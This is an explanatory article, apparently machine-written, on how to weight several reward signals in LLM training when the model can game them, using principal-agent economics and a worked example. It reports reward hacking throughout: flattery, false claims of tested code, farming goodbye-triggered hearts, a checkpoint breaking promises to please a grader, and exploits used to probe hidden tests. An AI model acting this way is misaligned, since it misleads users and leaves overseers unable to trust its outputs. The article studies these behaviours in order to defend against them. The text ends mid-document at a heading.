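# Weighting several training signals when the trained model can influence them

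## How several training signals become one reward, and how a model can influence them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing. Developers then train it further to make it a usable assistant. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model writes and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. Any score or label used in this process is a training signal, such as a software test result or a user's thumbs-up. An assistant has to meet several demands at once, so developers usually collect several training signals and combine them into one number, the reward, which training pushes the model to increase. Combining them requires someone to decide how much each signal counts.

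Weighting the signals is hard because the model can raise some of them without doing better work. An assistant whose reward includes thumbs-up clicks can earn more of them by solving people's problems or by flattering them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward in ways its designers did not intend and would not endorse. Some signals are much easier to hack than others, which is the main reason not to weight them all equally.

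### The training loop

One round of training starts with a prompt, say a request for a function that sorts invoices by date. The model writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Each answer receives a reward. The training program then changes the model's parameters slightly to make answers with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely, and moves on to the next prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this cycle for ChatGPT and names the training signals' "relative weighting" as one influence on the final behaviour, though it gives no weights.

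In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of the procedure, the quantity that drives each change is the advantage: how much better an answer scored than the other answers to the same prompt. In its simplest form, with K answers and rewards R₁ to R_K,

advantage of answer k = R_k − (R₁ + ... + R_K) / K.

Only the differences between answers' scores affect training. If a signal scores every answer one point too high, the extra point cancels out and training is unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about the related method of drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The errors to worry about are those that rank a worse answer above a better one.

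Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty limits both good and bad changes, so Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perfect Blend* that it does not directly fix a flawed score.

### The kinds of signal and their weighted sum

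A verifier is a program that checks an output against a rule or a known answer, such as a set of code tests. It works where answers are clearly right or wrong, mostly in mathematics and programming. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even in these fields, developers may want to reward qualities besides correctness, such as style and length.

For everything else, training needs some stand-in for human opinion. A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons of outputs. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the network learns to give each answer a number r such that

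probability that people prefer answer a to answer b = logistic(r(a) − r(b)),

where the logistic function turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. A judge model is a language model instructed to grade outputs, often against a written list of criteria that researchers call a rubric. User ratings are the thumbs, hearts and similar marks that people leave in ordinary use. Expert labels come from trained annotators who follow written guidelines. They cost more, and developers often spend them on training a reward model instead of scoring each new answer by hand.

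The usual way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

R = w₁·S₁ + w₂·S₂ + ... + wₙ·Sₙ

Each S is the score from one signal, and each w is its nominal weight, the number the designer multiplies that score by. A reward can include this kind of sum at more than one level. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every prompt has its own rubric, with positive weights for desired features and negative weights for undesired ones, and the judge model's verdicts add up to a single reward between 0 and 1. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a second coefficient to combine a rubric score of this kind with a score for whether the final answer is correct. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists several more systems that combine rule-based checks with a language model's judgments.

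Xu and colleagues at Meta reported in 2024 that developers often set the weights by intuition, and that the results did not carry over well from one case to another. They also objected to summing the signals, because the same weights then apply to every kind of prompt. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit everyday requests and still produce risky answers to dangerous ones. In later work at Meta, several of the same researchers avoided part of this problem by giving each signal its own set of prompts, so that the weights divided the training effort between tasks and no answer was scored by a sum of signals. The objection has force, but it concerns where a set of weights should apply, and the designer still has to choose the weights for each kind of prompt.

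### Three ways a model can influence its signals

The simplest way for a model to influence its reward requires neither intent nor a notion of reward. Suppose one of eight answers to a prompt ends with a cheerful goodbye, and a reward model scores it slightly higher for that. The update makes goodbyes a little more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and they score higher again. As Wahi notes, preferring high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on its scorer's mistakes. If this continues long enough, it leads to over-optimisation, where the reward still rises while real quality falls.

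*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a Llama model at Meta was trained partly on a network that predicts whether a user will tap a heart on a message. People often give hearts when a conversation closes warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. For each prompt, the training program drew four answers and used the selected one for the update. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no weight on the heart signal to 2.0% at a weight of 0.1 and 2.8% at 0.3. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even in response to gibberish. Hearts from real users rose by 28%, while helpfulness fell by 16%. Hacking may not explain the whole drop in helpfulness, since training effort spent on one signal is no longer available for another.

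The pattern also appears outside chat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often frontier models exploit loopholes in eight test environments. Averaged across models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the exploit rate on all but one of the evaluations. Influence by selection is thus well documented, and any choice of weights has to allow for it.

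Outputs can also change what the scorer believes. A person rating an answer often has little evidence beyond the answer itself. If the assistant writes "I have tested this and it works" above broken code, the rater thinks better of the code even though it hasn't improved. Training can produce such sentences through the same blind selection, so the two mechanisms overlap. The practical difference is that a misled rater supplies a wrong label in good faith, and any reward model trained on that label learns the error.

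The evidence for this is more mixed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists invented justifications and undue agreement with the user among the forms that reward hacking takes in practice. It also describes how training reinforces an authoritative tone because human raters approved of it. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and thinks that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Wahi reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised the share of outputs whose rationale a judge model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. Precision at the actual task, identifying defects, did not change. Because the gain came from optimising a prompt rather than from reinforcement learning,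 it shows that wording can greatly affect a judge's verdicts, but not how quickly a model would learn that wording in training.

Finally, a model may act on information about how it is scored. This is hard to observe, because a model that aims at the grader's approval and a model that aims at the user's goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by training opposite beliefs into two copies of a checkpoint (a saved stage of training) from OpenAI's o3 model. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they could keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the task.

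With a checkpoint from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the later checkpoint, the model's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. However, both checkpoints came from before o3's safety training, and the researchers invented the beliefs, so the percentages don't show how often a released model does this.

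Other observations support this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3's written reasoning referred to grading and oversight more often as the same training run went on, and that newer runs showed a similar rise. However, the rate of successful reward hacking that they could observe stayed very low over that period. Højmark and colleagues describe a pre-release test that provides evidence of a model exploiting its grader, rather than only reasoning about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol packing exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. There are therefore documented cases of models knowingly acting to influence their scores, at least in unfinished models and in evaluations. It is not yet clear how much of the reward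 gained in ordinary training comes from such behaviour.

A model can also influence its reward through retraining. When developers update a reward model, they collect fresh comparisons or ratings of what the trained model currently writes, so its habits enter the data for the next reward model. Han and colleagues trained their heart predictor on messages that Meta's own assistant had sent. A model that says goodbye more often will supply more goodbyes to the next dataset, whether or not anything in it represents that fact. The idea that a model would choose its answers now to make a later reward model more lenient remains conjecture. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic looked for reward-seeking beyond the current task in a model prone to reward hacking and found no evidence of it. This is a second-hand account of one model, so it is weak evidence either way.

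### Faithfulness, manipulability and noise

All of this suggests describing each signal by three properties.

A signal's faithfulness, b, is how much the signal rises when the output gets better by the standard people care about. For example, a test suite that includes leap years has some faithfulness, because a date function scores higher once it handles them.

Manipulability, m, is how much the model can raise a signal per unit of optimisation without improving the output. Meta's heart predictor was manipulable because needless goodbyes raised its score.

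Noise, measured by the variance σ², is random variation that would differ if someone scored the same output again. For example, two users may receive the same sound advice and only one of them clicks. A fixed error, by contrast, recurs whenever the same kind of output comes up, and the model can learn to exploit it during training.

None of these properties is enough on its own to set a signal's weight. A coin toss can't be manipulated, but it is worthless as a signal. An answer's word count has no noise, but a model can double it by padding. The conflict is only slightly milder among the signals that developers actually use. Users of a popular assistant produce so many ratings that Han and colleagues had a hundred thousand positive examples even though only about 0.1% of messages in their data carried a heart. The network trained on those hearts also predicted live users' reactions very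 well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts across ten model versions that nobody had optimised for hearts. But users' reactions are the wrong standard for requests such as medical advice, and the same network distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers and sometimes marked down proper refusals.

A model cannot use charm to pass a verifier such as a unit test, and a well-built test gives the same result each time. But Wang and colleagues stress that such checks are narrow. A program that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to both a careful derivation and a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. A designer who weighted signals only by how well they resist manipulation would put nearly all the weight on tests, and the assistant would get no training in anything the tests leave out.

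### The running example

Consider an assistant that writes code and gives advice. Its developers train it on three signals. Signal A is the share of hidden tests that its code passes, where "hidden" means that the developers keep the tests out of the model's view. Signal B is the score from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. Signal C is users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The reward is

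R = w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C.

Users never see most of the answers a model writes during training, so developers can either show users a sample of them or, as Meta did, train a network to predict clicks. In the example, C stands for actual clicks.

| Signal | What it tracks | How the assistant could raise it without better work | What would change on a second scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden tests | Whether the code does what the tests check | Writing special cases for inputs that the tests probably use | Little, apart from tests that depend on timing or random inputs |
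| B, reward model | Which answer people tend to prefer, for code and advice alike | Greater length, a confident tone, tidy formatting | Nothing: the same text gets the same number, so its mistakes are fixed errors |
| C, users' thumbs | Whether the user was content at the moment of clicking | Agreeing with the user, or claiming success | A good deal, depending on who sees the answer and who bothers to click |

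All three signals can contribute to the reward when the request is for code. A request for advice has no tests to run, so B and C alone determine the update, even though a pleasing manner can raise those two signals more easily than the first.

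## A formula for the weights

Employers face a similar problem to the developers in the running example. They want good work but can observe only some measures of it, and their employees can raise some of those measures without working any better. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, with the employer as the principal and the employee as the agent. Developers can use economists' models of this problem to turn faithfulness, manipulability and noise into one weight per signal, and to see which assumptions the weights depend on.

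### Paying an employee on imperfect measures

In the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom set out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal sees only noisy measures of the results. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus each measure multiplied by a weight, so the weights do the same job as the nominal weights in a training reward. Noise makes pay uncertain. The agent dislikes uncertainty, and the principal has to pay extra to make up for it. The best weights therefore maximise the value of the work, minus the cost of the effort, minus the cost of the uncertainty. When the tasks don't affect one another, this gives

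weight on task i = (value of one more unit of effort on i) / (1 + r·c_i·σ_i²),

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, c_i is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ_i² is the variance of the noise. The noisier the measure, the less it should count.

Their main interest is in tasks that do affect one another. They discuss a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which measure basic skills fairly well and higher-order thinking hardly at all. Suppose that the two skills are equally valuable, with a value of 1 each, and that the test is quite precise, with r·c·σ² = 0.05. If effort on one skill doesn't make the other harder to teach, the formula gives test scores a weight of 0.95. Now suppose that each hour of drilling makes it more tiring to teach thinking, and that this interaction is half as strong as the rise in cost within each task. The best weight falls to 0.48.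 If thinking is worth more than twice as much as basic skills, the weight becomes negative. (All this assumes that teachers put some effort into both skills even on a flat salary.)

In the extreme case, an employee can move effort freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one, like hours in a working day. If the measured task has any weight, the employee puts all their effort into it, so an employer who needs both done does best to pay a fixed wage. The equivalent in training would be to leave some kinds of prompt out of reinforcement learning and keep the model's existing behaviour on them. That makes sense only if the starting model does the unmeasured work reasonably well, just as the economic result depends on employees doing some work willingly.

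Teachers can also raise test scores without teaching anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in South Carolina who gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. They deal with this kind of manipulation only in a footnote. If manipulation wastes effort, the best incentives are weaker, and under a suitable assumption about how much effort manipulation takes, they are exactly the same as with noise. A formula for weighting training signals can therefore include both a term for gaming and a term for noise.

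There is some evidence that firms take these properties into account. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined incentive contracts for managers of car dealerships, using two indicators of risk, two of distortion and one of potential manipulation. Firms appeared to base the most important bonus on the best available measure, judged by these properties. The study can't show that the firms chose the best possible weights.

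### One signal

To apply the model to training, treat real work and gaming as two separate tasks. Let e be the amount of real work the assistant puts into its answers and g the amount of gaming, such as padding or flattery. A single signal then responds as follows:

S = b·e + m·g + noise.

Here b is the signal's faithfulness and m its manipulability. One unit of real work is worth 1 to the developers, and gaming is worth nothing. Doing e units of real work takes the model e²/2 in effort, and g units of gaming take g²/2, so each further unit of either takes more effort than the one before.

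With a weight of w on the signal, the model chooses e and g to maximise

w·(b·e + m·g) − e²/2 − g²/2.

One more unit of real work adds w·b to the expected reward and e to the cost, so the model stops adding work at e = w·b. By the same argument, it stops gaming at g = w·m. Raising the weight increases both but keeps their ratio at b/m, so developers with only one signal can change the total amount of real work and gaming but not the mix.

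Their net gain is the value of the real work minus the costs of effort and noise:

e − e²/2 − g²/2 − r·w²·σ²/2.

Substituting the model's choices turns this into w·b − w²·(b² + m² + rσ²)/2, which is largest when

w = b / (b² + m² + rσ²).

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by these two properties. On a graph with real work on the horizontal axis and gaming on the vertical axis, distortion is the angle between two arrows from the origin. One arrow points along the horizontal axis and represents what the developers value. The other ends at the point (b, m) and represents the signal. Baker uses the cosine of this angle to measure how well a signal matches the principal's aim, as Thiele (2007) explains in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*. A cosine of 1 means that the signal rewards exactly the right mix, and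 a cosine of 0 means that it rewards nothing of value.

At the best weight, the net gain splits into one factor for distortion and one for noise:

net gain = ½ · cos²(angle) · (b² + m²) / (b² + m² + rσ²).

A perfect signal would give ½. The table applies this to the three signals of the running example, with figures invented for illustration.

| Signal | b | m | rσ² | Angle | Signal-to-noise ratio, (b² + m²)/rσ² | Net gain if used alone, as a share of the ideal |
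|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden tests | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 21° | 14.6 | 82% |
| B, reward model | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 39° | 16.4 | 57% |
| C, users' thumbs | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 60° | 3.2 | 19% |

B has the best signal-to-noise ratio but is much worse than A, because the ratio counts any response to the model's behaviour as signal, and much of B's response is to gaming. Thiele proves more generally that the signal-to-noise ratio is enough to rank measures when they all reward the same mix of efforts. Otherwise, the ranking also depends on distortion and on how hard each task is for the agent. Even without noise, C would reach only 25% of the ideal. Most of its weakness comes from the angle, so collecting more clicks would not help much.

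The angle is a fair guide only when real work and gaming are equally difficult. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, examined the version of the model that Feltham and Xie introduced in 1994. Most later papers use this version and treat all tasks as equally difficult. When difficulty varies, a measure that points in exactly the right direction is no longer the best among equally precise ones. Changing the units of effort doesn't remove the problem, because it also changes the signal-to-noise ratio. Schnedler restores the usual result by adjusting that ratio for the difficulty of each task.

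In training, b and m must therefore both refer to the same unit of optimisation. Suppose that flattery takes the model a quarter of the effort the developers assumed. The model can then produce twice as much flattery with the same effort, so m doubles. A developer who compared one unit of better reasoning with one extra compliment, without accounting for how easily training produces each, would get the wrong angle.

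### Several signals

With several signals, the same real work can raise all of them. In the simplest case, each also has its own form of gaming: special cases for the tests, padding for the reward model, flattery for the users. Signal i is then

S_i = b_i·e + m_i·g_i + noise_i.

The reward is the weighted sum of the signals. The noise in one signal is independent of the noise in the others, and all costs are quadratic as before. The model now chooses

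e = w_1·b_1 + ... + w_n·b_n and g_i = w_i·m_i.

Every signal contributes to the motive for real work, while each form of gaming depends on one weight alone. Write d_i = m_i² + rσ_i² for the combined burden of gaming and noise that comes with signal i. The developers' net gain is

e − e²/2 − ½·(d_1·w_1² + ... + d_n·w_n²).

Now raise w_i very slightly. For each unit of extra weight, real work goes up by b_i. Another unit of real work is worth 1 and costs e, so the benefit is b_i·(1 − e). Gaming and noise become more costly by d_i·w_i. At the best weights, the benefit and the cost are equal:

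w_i = (1 − e)·b_i / d_i.

This still contains e, which depends on all the weights. To remove it, multiply both sides by b_i and add up over the signals. The left side becomes e, and so

e = (1 − e)·Σ b_j²/d_j, which means that 1 − e = 1 / (1 + Σ b_j²/d_j).

Putting this back into the previous equation gives the formula for the weights:

w_i = [b_i/d_i] / [1 + Σ b_j²/d_j], with d_i = m_i² + rσ_i².

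This closed form is derived here under the assumptions just stated. It is a special case of a matrix formula by Thiele, which allows any number of tasks and measures, tasks that make each other easier or harder, and noise shared across measures.

The numerator is faithfulness divided by the burden of gaming and noise. The denominator is the same for every signal, so the ratio between two weights depends only on those two signals' properties. Adding a fourth signal with its own form of gaming would lower all three existing weights without changing their ratios.

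Greater faithfulness always raises a signal's share of the total weight, but it can lower the weight itself. If b for the tests rises from 0.8 to 0.9, their share rises from 77% to 79% while their weight falls from 0.80 to 0.77. The weight falls because a signal that responds more strongly needs less weight to have the same effect.

For the running example, the formula gives these results:

| Signal | d | b/d | Weight | Share of total weight | Share if the developers ignore manipulation |
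|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden tests | 0.14 | 5.71 | 0.80 | 77% | 59% |
| B, reward model | 0.74 | 1.35 | 0.19 | 18% | 37% |
| C, users' thumbs | 2.04 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 5% | 4% |

The last column shows the weights a developer would choose by accounting for noise but not gaming, which means setting every m to zero. The main mistake is that B's share doubles, because the reward model returns the same score each time and so looks more reliable than it is. The trained model would then put 0.32 units of effort into gaming B, compared with 0.15 at the best weights. C gets a small weight either way because users' thumbs ratings are so noisy.

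The choice of weights matters, though perhaps less than one would expect. The best weights achieve 86% of the ideal net gain, weights that ignore manipulation achieve 81%, and three equal weights achieve 68% even at the best overall level. Using the tests alone achieves 82%, but that figure depends on treating real work as a single quantity, so it doesn't by itself justify dropping the other two signals. An assistant's real work includes clear explanations and sound advice, which tests don't measure. The teachers' example shows what goes wrong when a heavily weighted test covers only part of the job.

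Requests for advice have no tests, so the developers need separate weights for them. If B and C have the same properties there as on code, their weights become 0.52 and 0.13. Each is larger than before because A no longer provides part of the incentive for real work, but their total is only 0.65, compared with 1.03 for the three signals on code. The formula thus gives weaker training incentives where the signals are easier to game, for the same reason that Holmstrom and Milgrom expect weak incentives in jobs that are hard to measure.

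### When signals share a weakness, or gaming does harm

The assumption that each signal has its own form of gaming is convenient but often wrong. People who compare answers for the reward model and users who click on thumbs may well be swayed by the same flattery. Suppose that one unit of flattery raises B by 0.8 and C by 1.2. The model then chooses a single amount of flattery, 0.8·w_B + 1.2·w_C, and incurs the penalty for it only once. Squaring that sum produces the old terms for each signal plus a cross term, 2 · 0.96 · w_B·w_C. In matrix form, the off-diagonal entries are now 0.96 (0.8 times 1.2) instead of zero.

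With this one change, the weights become 0.78 for A, 0.32 for B and −0.10 for C. C's weight turns negative because C now helps detect flattery. An answer that users like much more than its reward-model score predicts has probably flattered them. Subtracting some of C from the reward cancels part of the flattery in B, so B can safely have a larger weight.

C's weight would be positive only if its faithfulness were above about 1.3, which is more than B's 1.0. Partial overlap can also make C's weight negative, which happens once the off-diagonal term exceeds 0.52, a little over half its value for identical flattery.

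A negative weight on thumbs-up is risky in practice because the model could earn reward by irritating users, without improving its answers. Holmstrom and Milgrom noticed the same problem with employees. Their formula can give a desirable activity a negative weight, but if the agent can freely lower the measure, the best feasible weight may be zero, even for a perfectly precise measure. If the developers rule out negative weights, C gets zero, A gets 0.83 and B gets 0.20. The net gain falls only slightly, from 86.4% of the ideal to 85.6%.

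So far gaming has only wasted effort. Padding may fit that description, but a false claim that the code works can lead someone to install it. Suppose that every form of gaming is separate again and that each unit does harm of 0.5, half the value of a unit of real work. The condition for the best weight becomes

w_i = [b_i·(1 − e) − 0.5·m_i] / d_i, or zero if this is negative.

Thiele's set-up has no harmful tasks, but the algebra is the same when a task has negative value. The weights on B and C drop to zero, and A's weight is about 0.83. Under the original assumptions, a signal with any faithfulness got some weight, because the first bit of gaming caused almost no loss. With harm, a signal gets weight only if it is faithful enough for its benefit to outweigh the harm from the gaming it encourages. C fails this test once harm exceeds 0.11 per unit, and B once it exceeds 0.36.

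Whether a signal enters the reward depends on its ratio of faithfulness to manipulability, and not directly on its noise. It also depends on which other signals are available. The reward model (B) drops out on code because the tests can provide most of what it contributes with less gaming. On a request for advice, where there are no tests, it gets a weight of 0.34 at the same level of harm.

| Case | w_A | w_B | w_C |
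|---|---|---|---|
| Code, separate gaming | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Code, same flattery raises B and C | 0.78 | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| The same, with negative weights barred | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Code, separate gaming with harm of 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice, separate gaming | no tests | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Advice, separate gaming with harm of 0.5 | no tests | 0.34 | 0 |

### How far a trained model resembles the economic agent

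The formula penalizes noise because an employee dislikes uncertain pay. A language model in training has no such dislike, so r must represent something else. It would most naturally represent slower learning, since noise makes each update partly random and the developers need more scored answers to get the same improvement. On this reading, r depends on how many answers the developers can score, not on the model's preferences. Holmstrom and Milgrom leave room for this kind of reinterpretation when they point out, crediting a model by George Baker, that imperfect measurement can cause losses even when the agent doesn't mind risk.

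Nobody has derived the right value of r for a training run from these economic models, but in the running example r has little effect on the shares. They are about 81%, 14% and 4% with r at zero, and 74%, 21% and 5% with r at twice its assumed value.

Effort is a harder case. An employer has to compensate a worker for effort, whereas a model asks for nothing. The real constraint is how far training moves the model, which the KL penalty often limits. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, build this constraint into a game with two players. The reward designer moves first and chooses a reward. The model then responds as well as it can under the KL penalty, so that

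new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / c),

where c is the strength of the penalty. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. With those values as the reward and c = 1, the neutral answer becomes more common but only reaches 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, it reaches 69%, and the user's average satisfaction rises from 1.23 to 1.69. The best reward to train on can therefore differ from what people value, even when the designer knows exactly what they value.

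Replacing the cost of effort with a limit on movement leaves the relative weights unchanged. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, much like the assumed cost. Suppose the developers don't mind movement itself but have a fixed budget for it, which real work, gaming and noise all use up. Getting as much real work as possible from that budget again requires weights proportional to b_i/d_i, and the budget determines only their overall size. The shares are still 77%, 18% and 5%, but the individual values of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.05 no longer apply.

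Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan's *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar division between scale and direction. It models copies of a language model that each maximise a reward within a fixed budget. A larger budget allows more output but no new mix of qualities. When the reward depends only on coarse features of the output, some mixes can't be reached with any reward function the paper allows. The reward comes from a prompt and the budget is the computing effort spent on answering, so this is not a theory of training, but it does suggest a limit on what weights can do. If none of the signals distinguishes a careful explanation from a glib one, no weighting of them will favour the careful one.

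The weighted sum is an assumption. Schnedler acknowledges that linear pay is a substantial simplification, since the best pay scheme for a single task is not linear. Wang, Lin and colleagues find that the best bounded reward in their game has a threshold: full reward for every answer above a certain value to the user and none for answers below it. They report that this reward beat or tied with each alternative more than 66% of the time on average, with GPT-4 as the judge. They tested it by steering fixed models as the models wrote answers, without retraining them. Their result also assumes that the designer's score reflects the user's real preferences. The case for a threshold is weaker with signals like B and C, because a poor answer earns the full reward if flattery lifts it over the threshold.

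The formula also treats b, m and σ² as fixed, but they change during training. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model best suited to pay over a short period, such as a month or a quarter, and the same caution applies to a training run. The employee in their model knows every way of gaming from the first day, whereas a language model has to produce a trick by chance before training can reinforce it, so manipulability may look low at the start and rise later.

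Under the exponential formula above, a small extra reward for a habit that appears in a share p of answers raises that share in proportion to p·(1 − p). In Meta's experiment, 2.8% of replies contained "bye" at the highest weight, compared with 0.72% originally. At the higher share, the same small reward would increase the habit nearly four times as fast. Anyone who set the weights from the starting model's behaviour would therefore have underestimated the danger.

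These differences don't change the direction of each effect. A signal should get a smaller share of the weight if it is easier to game or noisier, and a larger share if it is more faithful. Two signals with a common weakness should get less than they would separately, and harmful gaming can justify leaving a signal out. The exact weights are much less certain, mainly because they depend on the square of m. If the hidden tests turn out to be twice as easy to game as the developers thought, with m at 0.6 instead of 0.3, A's share falls from 77% to 54% and B's rises from 18% to 37%. An error of that size in m is easy to make, which is a reason to reduce a signal's weight if it is unclear how easily it can be gamed.

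## Measuring how faithful each signal is

The formula for the weights needs a value of b for every signal. To estimate one, developers need a trusted check, a slow or costly assessment of real quality that they keep out of the reward. For the assistant in the running example, it might be an experienced engineer who spends half an hour running and reading each answer. The procedure has four steps:

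1. Pick prompts from the training set and have the current model write several answers to each.
2. Score every answer with each signal and with the trusted check.
3. For each prompt, subtract the average score of its answers. This leaves how far each answer was above or below the others.
4. For each signal, fit a straight line that predicts these differences from the same differences in the trusted check. The slope of the line is the estimate of b.

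If the engineer rates one answer a point higher than another, and the hidden tests score it 0.8 points higher on average, then the slope b for the tests is 0.8. Studies more often report the correlation, which equals b times the spread of real quality divided by the spread of the signal. Noise lowers the correlation even when b is high, and the formula accounts for noise separately, so it needs b rather than the correlation.

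The answers have to come from the current model, because a signal that works well on other models' writing may work badly on this one's. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers and measured how often each ranked pairs of answers correctly. The one that had seen none of the trained model's answers ranked 76% of pairs correctly on a public dataset, but only 59% on the trained model's answers. Reward models with this pattern were poor training signals and tended to cause reward hacking. Even a good estimate of b goes out of date as training changes what the model writes.

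### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Step 3 is needed because only differences between answers to the same prompt drive the update. Suppose the assistant writes two answers to an easy request, with real quality of 9 and 7, and two to a hard one, with quality of 4 and 2. The reward model scores the first pair 8 and 9, and the second pair 3 and 4. Across all four answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.84 with quality, because it correctly gives higher scores to the answers to the easy request. But within each pair it gives the worse answer the higher score, so training on it would make the assistant worse.

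A milder version of this problem occurs in practice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the grades and 81% of the variance in the labels. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Choosing the highest-graded answer for each prompt achieved 21% of the possible gain over choosing at random.

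All five judge models in a smaller comparison had the same kind of gap. The correlation was 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts for the best judge, GPT-5.2, and 0.31 overall and 0.23 within prompts for the worst, Llama-3.3-70B. The choice of answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main sample, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the model was no better at telling similar answers apart.

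Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and ties give training nothing to learn from. Comparing two answers directly removed most ties and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61% on matched pairs. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

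Landesberg studied how fixed judges select answers and applies the result to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The analogy is strong for GRPO and similar methods. It also shows the limits of the 0.95 correlation that Han and colleagues found for their heart predictor. That figure comes from comparing the averages of ten model versions, so it doesn't show whether the predictor could pick the better of two replies to the same message.

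### How many answers to check

The standard error of a correlation r, meaning the typical size of its sampling error, is roughly (1 − r²)/√n for n answers. With 400 answers and a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.75/20, or about 0.04, so the true correlation probably lies between 0.43 and 0.57.

This is slightly optimistic, because subtracting each prompt's average loses one answer's worth of data per prompt. Four answers to each of 100 prompts count as 300 independent answers, which gives a standard error of 0.043, while two answers to each of 200 prompts count as 200 and give 0.053.

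A signal may also work much better on some prompts than on others. Landesberg allows for this by repeatedly resampling whole prompts and recalculating the correlation. The resulting 95% interval for the correlation of 0.27 runs from 0.23 to 0.30, about twice as wide as the simple formula would give. If the interval for the 400 answers widened by the same factor, their standard error would be nearer 0.09. That is precise enough to separate a useful signal from a useless one, but probably not to rank two signals with correlations of 0.5 and 0.4. Halving the error would take four times as many answers, or 800 hours of the engineer's time instead of 200.

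### When qualities or signals overlap

Better answers are often longer. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores regardless of quality, fitting a line to quality alone will overstate how faithful the model is. A joint regression corrects this by estimating the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) regressed the scores of two open reward models on 19 text features labelled by GPT-4 Turbo, with a separate constant for each prompt. The second model's training data included 160,800 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness that the first model's did not. With the other features held constant, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one under the first model and 2.09 points higher under the second. Eloquence, which nobody had meant to reward, still added 0.81 points.

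Overlapping signals require a joint regression in the other direction, which predicts quality from all the signals at once. Suppose B and C each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and 0.8 with each other. With all variables scaled to the same spread, each signal gets a coefficient of 0.28, and their best combination has a correlation of 0.53 with quality, hardly better than either alone. If B and C were uncorrelated with each other, that combination would reach 0.71. If instead C's correlation with quality were only 0.3 and the other correlations stayed the same, C's coefficient would be −0.28, even though C on its own would still be positively correlated with quality.

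Using these coefficients as weights would be a mistake. If the signals otherwise contain only independent noise, the coefficients are proportional to b/σ², as are the weights the formula gives when the model can't manipulate anything. The coefficients are also less certain than separate estimates. A correlation of 0.8 between two signals makes the standard errors about two-thirds larger. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature when the others explained more than 80% of its variance.

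### Qualities that no signal measures

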